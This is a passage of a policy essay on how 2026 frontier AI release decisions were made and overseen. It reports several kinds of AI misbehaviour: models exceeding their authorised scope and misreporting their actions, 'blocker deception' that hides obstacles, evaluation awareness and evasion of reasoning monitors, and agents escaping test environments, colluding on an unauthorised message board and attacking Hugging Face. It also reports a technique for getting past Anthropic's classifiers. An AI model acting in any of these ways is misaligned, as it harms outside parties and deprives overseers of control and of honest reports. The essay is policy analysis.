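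Safety review changed the release date here, as the first explanation predicts, even though OpenAI was releasing models quickly. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. The decision also seems to have gone beyond OpenAI's written thresholds, which have no level for honesty or staying within scope. But it matches the company's promise, after the flattering update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch.

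OpenAI gave the public much less evidence about the model it cancelled than about the models it released. It published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, including results from outside evaluators. It confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Developers normally write system cards for releases, so a model that fails may never get one. Outsiders then cannot check how bad the result was or whether the same standard would have stopped an earlier model.

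Independent academics made a similar complaint in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout, but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He did not want such decisions to depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate releasing it. He also said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

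Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared may leave the underlying cause in place. OpenAI's results give some reason to worry about this. In early September it reported that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the new test, and before the end of the month it was cancelling the model's successor for going beyond its authority. Astra's score of 0% was a poor guide to how its successor would behave, although there may be other reasons for this. OpenAI may have used different tests for the two models, and a more persistent model may be harder to restrain.

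### GPT-6.2 Astra: released

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it cancelled GPT-6.1. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, OpenAI lost between 17 and 47 days of sales of one model, while GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. OpenAI also released a smaller model from the cancelled generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, which Willison (2026) lists with its price in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*.

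The Associated Press called the September decision a delay and other outlets called it a cancellation, but the difference may be smaller than it sounds. The version number does not establish whether GPT-6.2 is largely the same model after more training or a different one. If it is largely the same, OpenAI found and fixed a fault and released the product a few weeks late, but if it is a different model, OpenAI gave up more.

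OpenAI launched the new model in ChatGPT's workplace version, its coding tool and its developer service on the same day (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). It had released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying users over the following days. OpenAI advertised the new model as 5.2 points better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

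OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it launched the model. The company rated the model Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI also rated the model High for the ability to speed up AI research. None of these ratings prevented the release, because OpenAI's rules allow a model to reach a threshold if its safeguards are adequate.

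The system card has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model hides an obstacle that stopped it from doing its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked them. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduced these omissions.

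OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less accurately than its predecessor. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released a model that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting. The two decisions may well be consistent, since the second model's decline may have been smaller and its better behaviour on scope may have made up for it. But outsiders can't tell unless OpenAI publishes GPT-6.1's scores and the pass marks it applied. Until then, a critic can just as easily suppose that the company could accept missing a date in October but not another in November.

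The trend toward models that are harder to monitor also continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes system card findings that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI, which had promised in September to take this trend seriously, again judged it acceptable for release.

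In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It then paused the training of its most advanced models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that 20 House Democrats asked Altman to keep the pause until there was independent oversight and to protect employees who raised concerns. GPT-6.2 came out 17 days after that report. The release did not necessarily break any promise, because a pause in training does not rule out releasing a model that is already finished.

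### The release decisions compared

| Model | Planned date | Test result | Decision | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | None announced | Not published | Anthropic held it until March 2023 | Company statement |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | About two weeks after the order to build it | Not published | Released 30 November, reportedly without telling the board | Leak; former director's allegation |
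| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Not public | Safety board had not reviewed it | Microsoft tried it on users | Sworn testimony; Microsoft's admission |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Mid-May | Passed after about a week of testing | Released on time | Leaks, partly confirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | None announced | Unpublished for 22 days | Released 25 March | Public dates |
| o3, 2025 | Mid-April | Some testers had less than a week | Released 16 April | Leak |
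| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Late April | Good scores, uneasy testers | Released 25 April, withdrawn within days | Admission |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | April, then June | Too little improvement in ability | Postponed | Leak |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Early July | Unpublished for 42 days | Released 9 July | Public dates |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Mid-July | More safety tests needed | Postponed to 5 August | Company statement |
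| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | None announced | Critical for hacking; better behaved but harder to monitor | Slowed in August, released 3 September | Company statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October | Worse than its predecessor on scope and on reporting its actions | Cancelled 28 September | Leak, then company statement |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | None announced | Mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra; worse at admitting obstacles in two tests | Released 17 November | Company documents |

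Neither explanation accounts for every case. Most likely, commercial plans set the usual release date, and a safety review can move it, mostly by weeks, when the result is clear and the company has another product to sell in the meantime. In the cases from 2022 to early 2025, commercial plans mostly prevailed over reviews. Reviews had more influence in the later cases, perhaps because the models had become dangerous enough to alarm the companies selling them.

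Nine of the table's 13 rows are OpenAI decisions, partly because the company publishes a lot and many of its employees talk to journalists. The table therefore doesn't show which developer is the most careless, since a company that publishes little and whose employees don't talk to journalists would hardly appear in it.

### Delays that nobody hears about

Leaks can make a developer seem to rush releases more often than it does. A developer that moves a launch from March to May because of a bad test doesn't need to tell anyone, and employees have more reason to call a reporter when they think the company is rushing than when they think it is being careful. Suppose a developer rushes ten models and delays ten others for safety. If staff leak half of the rushed releases but only one in ten of the delays, the public hears of five rushed releases and one delay, and concludes that the company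 almost always puts the date first.

Companies can keep even a model's existence secret. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had since deactivated it without ever naming it publicly. Outsiders know of that model only because of the attack, and other models may have failed a review without the public ever learning of them. Companies may also have released models despite failed tests. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 only after a leak, and leaks don't reveal every test result that a company decides to overlook.

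The circumstances of that cancellation also weaken it as evidence. When OpenAI made the decision, it was facing lawsuits over deaths and other harm, a Senate investigation, and Van Hollen's demand that it consider withdrawing GPT-6 Astra. It announced the cancellation the day before technology executives met President Trump in Washington and Altman addressed OpenAI's annual developer conference. Van Hollen noted in a statement the next day, published by Targeted News Service, that the decision followed his letter, but this timing does not prove that the letter had any effect.

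This pressure weakens the evidence, as an example with invented percentages shows. Someone might start out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and assume that a company cancels a model with such results 80% of the time if safety review governs and 10% of the time if commercial pressure does. One cancellation then makes review eight times as likely as commercial pressure, or about 89% likely. But a commercially driven company watched by senators and judges might cancel half the time, just to avoid another scandal. The same cancellation then makes review only 1.6 times as likely, or about 62%. A reader who trusts OpenAI more or less would choose different percentages.

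Cancelling a release protects the people the model would have harmed, whatever the company's motive. The motive does matter for predicting the company's next decision. If OpenAI held the model back because of its test results, it should do the same without outside pressure, but if it did so because Congress was watching, that protection will last only as long as Congress keeps watching.

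## What limited release achieves and what it misses

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra outright, but developers rarely do this. A developer with doubts about a model more often releases part of it, or lets some people use it before others. The delay gives the rest of the world time to prepare, but how much it helps depends on what the developer holds back and what people with early access accomplish in the meantime.

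| Model | What the developer limited | For how long | Could the developer reverse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The size of the published model | Almost nine months | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Who could use it | Nine weeks, until a public version with safeguards | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (2026) | What each user could do with it | Indefinitely | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | What the model learned in training | Until someone retrains it | No |

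### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model on about eight million web pages to continue any text it was given, and the output could stay coherent for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

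*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and several universities studied GPT-2's risks in the meantime. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version before it and 6.07 for the one before that, so the last step added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which the company thought too inaccurate to rely on alone. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model.

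That result is hard to interpret. The staged release may have worked, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since spammers don't say which software they use. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that month two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized version, which cost about $50,000 in computing. For roughly the last ten weeks of the staged release, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model very similar to one that anyone could already download.

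Releasing a model in growing sizes lets the developer learn from each version before deciding on the next. But this works only if the dangerous ability grows gradually with size, and OpenAI could not have recalled any version that turned out badly.

### Mythos Preview and its first users

Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview rather than limiting the model itself. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations, provided they met Anthropic's security requirements.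 A week later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The chosen defenders therefore had a head start of 63 days from the announcement, although some had started several weeks earlier.

They found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic gave details of some of them in an update on 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

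Repairs to open-source software, much of which is maintained by volunteers, were slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic pointed out that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, but admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

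The later figures are not much better. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 flaws reported to 680 open-source projects and 629 known repairs, or 12%. This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the November count includes minor flaws and the work of other Claude models. Some of the reports were only days old, and Anthropic may have missed repairs that maintainers didn't announce. But as far as the company knew, most of the reported flaws remained unrepaired more than a month after it judged that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview.

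The security expert Schneier (2026) criticized the May report in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He disputed that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, found something "fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, and it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it has not altered the description. The fingerprints address part of Schneier's complaint, but they do not show how serious a flaw is.

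Anthropic also failed to keep the model within the chosen group. A few members of a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group still had access more than two weeks later. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The defenders' head start therefore depended partly on unapproved users choosing not to misuse the model.

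Glasswing probably helped most where organisations could repair their own products. A company with paid engineers can start fixing a flaw the day after finding it, while a volunteer maintainer with a day job may receive 30 reports at once and have little time to fix them.

### How long a head start should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *The Oracle's Gambit* to work out how long defenders should have a model to themselves. In their game, a lab decides when to release its new model, a defender tries to repair software flaws, and an adversary tries to exploit them. It is a Stackelberg game, meaning that the lab moves first, knowing the other two will respond as well as they can.

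The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The lab can give the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender and make the adversary wait *W* weeks, or withhold it from both for the whole game. Anyone without the new model uses the previous one.

Each side has to complete a series of steps. The defender must find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out. The adversary only has to find the flaw and build a working attack, and can then strike every week. If a step has a probability *p* of succeeding in any week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average, and a better model raises *p*. Landolt and colleagues estimate, for example, that an adversary with Mythos Preview has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of turning it into an attack. That makes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation for the other cases gives these averages for a single flaw:

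| | Both sides have Mythos Preview | Only the defender has it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary is ready to attack | 7.1 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Defender sends out a repair | 10.2 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Every user has installed the repair | 19.2 weeks | 19.2 weeks |

If both sides get the model, the adversary is usually ready about three weeks before the repair is. If the adversary has only Claude Opus 4.6, the repair usually comes first, though many users still have to install it. The table omits a second route in the game, in which the adversary studies a published repair to find the flaw it fixes.

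A better model helps the defender little if the adversary has it too. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides successively better models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. The adversary has fewer steps to complete, and users take nine weeks to install a fix no matter how good the model is.

To find the best waiting period, the lab compares the benefit to the defender with its own cost of delay:

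*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*

Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare, which is mainly the expected damage counted as a negative number, and *c* is the lab's loss from each week of delay. One unit equals a week's damage from attacks on an unrepaired flaw. Landolt and colleagues calculate *u*(*W*) for each possible *W* by working out what each side should do in the last week of the game, then going back week by week to the beginning. The best waiting period is the one with the highest *U*(*W*).

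For Mythos Preview, with two flaws and *c* set at 0.05, the calculated wait is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with immediate release, the defender's welfare improves by 3.48 units and the lab loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 units, for a net gain of 2.28. The attack frequency falls from 0.34 to 0.27, the same as with GPT-4o.

The 24-week figure is weakly supported. It assumes defenders have two flaws to deal with. With one flaw, the best wait is 12 weeks, and real defenders have thousands. Nobody has measured what a week's delay costs a lab, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and chose one at which the best wait was neither zero nor the maximum. For Mythos Preview, some wait was best at every cost they examined, so the case for waiting is stronger than the case for any particular length.

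The weekly probabilities are also estimates. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and asked each to convert published test scores into probabilities. They then randomly varied the probabilities to allow for disagreement among the five. In the version with one flaw, a waiting period was best in 95% of 150 trials for Mythos Preview. But because one model played all five experts, their estimates may share its mistakes, which the trials would not reveal.

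The game's most important assumption is that the adversary has only the previous model until the lab decides to release the new one. It includes no leaks or competing labs, but an unauthorised group reportedly had Mythos Preview on the first day, and rivals were working on their own models. The recommended wait of 24 weeks from 7 April would have ended on 22 September, and Anthropic judged that comparable open-weight models had arrived by late September. The wait would just about have fitted into the time available, but only by luck, because the calculation ignores rivals.

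Landolt and colleagues also treat all defenders as one player who gets the model immediately and can see the adversary's progress. Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, none of which could observe attackers this way. The game would presumably favour a shorter restriction if most defenders had to wait for the model along with the adversary.

Finally, the lab in the game counts all damage to the defender as its own loss. A company that bore only a third of the damage would gain 1.16 units from a 24-week wait but lose 1.2, so it would rather release the model immediately than wait that long, though it might accept a shorter delay. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a lab weighing its private losses may choose too short a wait.

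### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gave the chosen defenders much less than 24 weeks before the public got Fable 5. But it blocked Fable from helping with hacking, so in the game's terms it tried to keep the adversary waiting after general release. It still offers one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

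Fable 5 launched on 9 June with safeguards called classifiers, which check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

This arrangement is better than withholding the model from the public. An accountant loses almost nothing, and a security team can apply for the version it needs. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access, so a defender no longer has to be a Glasswing partner to get access.

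In June, however, the classifiers sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, including questions from people developing new medicines. Anthropic had chosen to release Fable quickly with overly broad blocks and narrow them later. By August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards just as strong, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

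The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of safety. Suppose Anthropic's old classifiers blocked 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the new ones block 450. If those 450 include all 50 harmful requests, the only change is that 550 harmless requests are no longer blocked. If they include only 40, ten harmful requests now get through, even though the total blocked is the same.

A bigger concern is that anyone with access to Fable could reach Mythos with one successful jailbreak, whereas with Mythos Preview, outsiders first had to get into the system. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed the export controls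 that took both models offline, because of a technique for getting around the safeguards. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The technique may have been narrower than a universal jailbreak, so the earlier tests weren't necessarily wrong, but they had not prepared Anthropic for it.

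Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed, but wants them to take enough time and resources that it can catch the people using them. To help do this, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This approach works only because Anthropic hosts the models.

The design also requires Anthropic to know which abilities need blocking. In its biology tests, graders estimated that reproducing the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below its higher biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but asked what number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that these tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability.

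### Removing hacking material from Kimi

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't give different users different safeguards for long, because users can remove them. Moonshot instead tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. It released the model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

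The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it took away only about a sixth of the improvement that the new model would otherwise have made over its predecessor (9.5 of 57.5 points). This is not very surprising, since hacking depends largely on understanding software, and a company that wants to sell a good programming model cannot remove that understanding.

Even so, Moonshot's approach has an advantage over refusal training. A criminal who removes the refusals from an ordinary open-weight model gets back an ability that was there all along, whereas he would have to teach Kimi what it missed. Someone with the right material and enough computing power could do so, and a defender would have to do the same work to get a fully capable tool. The approach seems worthwhile as an additional obstacle for unskilled criminals, but Kimi's published version is still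 far better at hacking than the model it replaced.

### Harm before release

All these designs take effect when a developer lets other people use a model or its weights. Landolt and colleagues also assume in their game that "the lab itself does not directly cause harm". In July 2026, the month their paper appeared, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before any customer could use them.

Agents running on the experimental models got out of their test environment and onto the public internet. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on a message board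 OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

Usage policies, vetting and classifiers mostly guard against people who want to do harm, but no user had asked for any of this, so there was no one to refuse or ban. Hugging Face had no say either, because a company can be attacked without being a customer.

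OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test, according to a statement quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). Testing this way is sensible because a developer that wants to know the most a model can do has to let it try. But with safeguards off, only the sealed environment and the monitoring protect outsiders. The environment failed, and OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had not flagged what the agents were doing.

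Anthropic's Claude models also hacked three companies during tests run without the monitoring and classifiers that protect the public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not represent the settings in which they have used the model. If so, a model can look safe in its system card because testers examined it with stronger safeguards than it had in the laboratory.

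OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The company paused some training, tightened its controls on staff use, and in August published a technical report on the attack. It paused training again in September after another escape, which suggests that the first repairs were not enough, although OpenAI may also have been looking harder for escapes by then.

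California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the California Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details about all the incidents. No court has ruled on these claims.

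The figure of 80 is hard to judge without those details. Opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company might both count as a loss of control. OpenAI may also have run millions of tests.

One remedy for harm before release is to treat the first use by a developer's own staff as the first stage of release, much as the SAFE AI Act would. A strict rule could delay the tests that reveal whether a model is dangerous. A more practical rule would probably require the developer to show that its test environment can contain the model before anyone switches off the safeguards.

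## Whether outside checks change release decisions

A developer that has to prove its test environment is secure needs someone outside the company to assess the proof. In late 2026 the candidates were the European Commission, two American states, the US administration, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the courts. None of them has to approve every advanced model before its release. They differ in whether they act before release, whether they can block it, whether they have to give reasons, and whether anyone can appeal.

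### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must test the model, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to release it.

The Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that signs must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it goes on the market, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. But the AI Office does not have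 to approve the report, so the company can submit it and release the model the same day.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €30 billion could be fined €900 million. The company has a right to respond before the Commission fines it, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

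On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers apply only from release, which would have been too late to protect Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that a developer must assess a model's risks throughout the model's life, and that a company whose model got out of its test environment probably assessed them badly. Both arguments seem to have some merit.

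### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes a developer's promises legally binding. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model no later than its release. Google published its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model in 2025. Doing the same today with a model covered by the law would be illegal.

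SB 53 does not let the state block a release. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, each week of delay cost a developer $2 million. Paying the maximum fine for one violation would therefore cost the developer less than delaying a release by four days, although it might also worry about its reputation.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model High for hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work by itself for long periods, and it did not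 think GPT-5.3-Codex could.

The dispute shows how much SB 53 depends on what the developer wrote in its own framework. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise framework than a vague one, so the law gives company lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and repeat violations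 can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Like California, New York will be able to penalize developers for missing or misleading documents but not stop them from releasing a model.

### The federal government's summer

The US government's testing body, CAISI, was already evaluating models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*.

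On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the intelligence agencies a larger role through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would use a classified test to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

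The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order requires no wait between then and general release. It also does not cover biological weapons or set out what officials should do if they find something alarming. Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, he could not lawfully have required licences unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one.

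Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had been public for three days. Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", the British broadcaster LBC reported.

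The government did not publish the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities". The company suggested there had been a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it as wanting a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

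The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The models had been unavailable for 19 days and returned with a classifier that blocked the technique that had prompted the order. An outside check had therefore improved a safeguard, but only after the public had the model.

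OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it first released the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Altman called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as not wanting "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. On 8 July the administration let OpenAI release the model widely, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

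GPT-5.6, which was delayed by 12 days, is the clearest case of an outside body changing a release before the public got the model. The effect of the delay is unknown because the government has not published what it tested, what it found or why it was satisfied. Officials may have found a serious weakness and had OpenAI fix it, or they may have let the model through unchanged.

The framework was due at the start of August. The administration reportedly finished it but declined to publish it. In October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or who could see it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

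OpenAI told the administration in August that it planned to delay GPT-6 Astra, so officials at least knew about the model before its release in September. Senator Van Hollen had to ask, among other things, whether they reviewed it under the framework.

### Licensing without due process

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system without the procedures that should come with one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, likewise called the system "de facto involuntary". Both argue that government requests stopped being optional on 12 June, because once officials had taken one company's best models off the market, its rivals could guess what might happen if they refused.

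No rule requires developers to get permission before a launch, and they can legally ignore the framework. The government has publicly intervened in only two launches, and officials may have had good reasons for doing so. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate", and another administration might have done the same.

The reply is right about the law but has little bearing on what OpenAI did in June. OpenAI had planned an open launch, dropped the plan because officials asked, and waited until they agreed. For that model, the process worked like a licence. That doesn't mean every later model needs one, and nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether they do, because the framework is secret.

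The system is also weaker than licensing, because officials have to find the problem themselves, decide to intervene, and choose a legal tool designed for something else. A model that nobody in the government happens to worry about is released without intervention.

The due-process complaint is much stronger than the licensing label. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), AI policy consultant De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release, since they have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. She objects that a developer cannot find out whether its model is covered, how long a review can last, how officials choose the partners, or how to contest a decision.

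Keeping the test secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but that reason doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret. American export rules have long publicly specified the encryption key length or processor speed that triggers a review, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants the same for AI. The government could publish the kinds of hacking ability that matter, or use computing power as a rough first screen, though developers can get around a computing threshold by improving a model after its main training.

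Under De Mooy's time limit, a review would end in release unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency that missed the deadline would let even a dangerous model through. Under the MONITOR Act, by contrast, the model stays off the market until the regulator acts.

The safer default depends partly on the agency's workload, and 30 days looks manageable. If developers submitted 20 models a year, the upper end of Belfield's estimate, and each review took the full 30 days, the agency would have about 1.6 models under review on average (20 × 30 / 365). Even with three times as many models, it would have about five, so the quality of its staff would matter more than their number.

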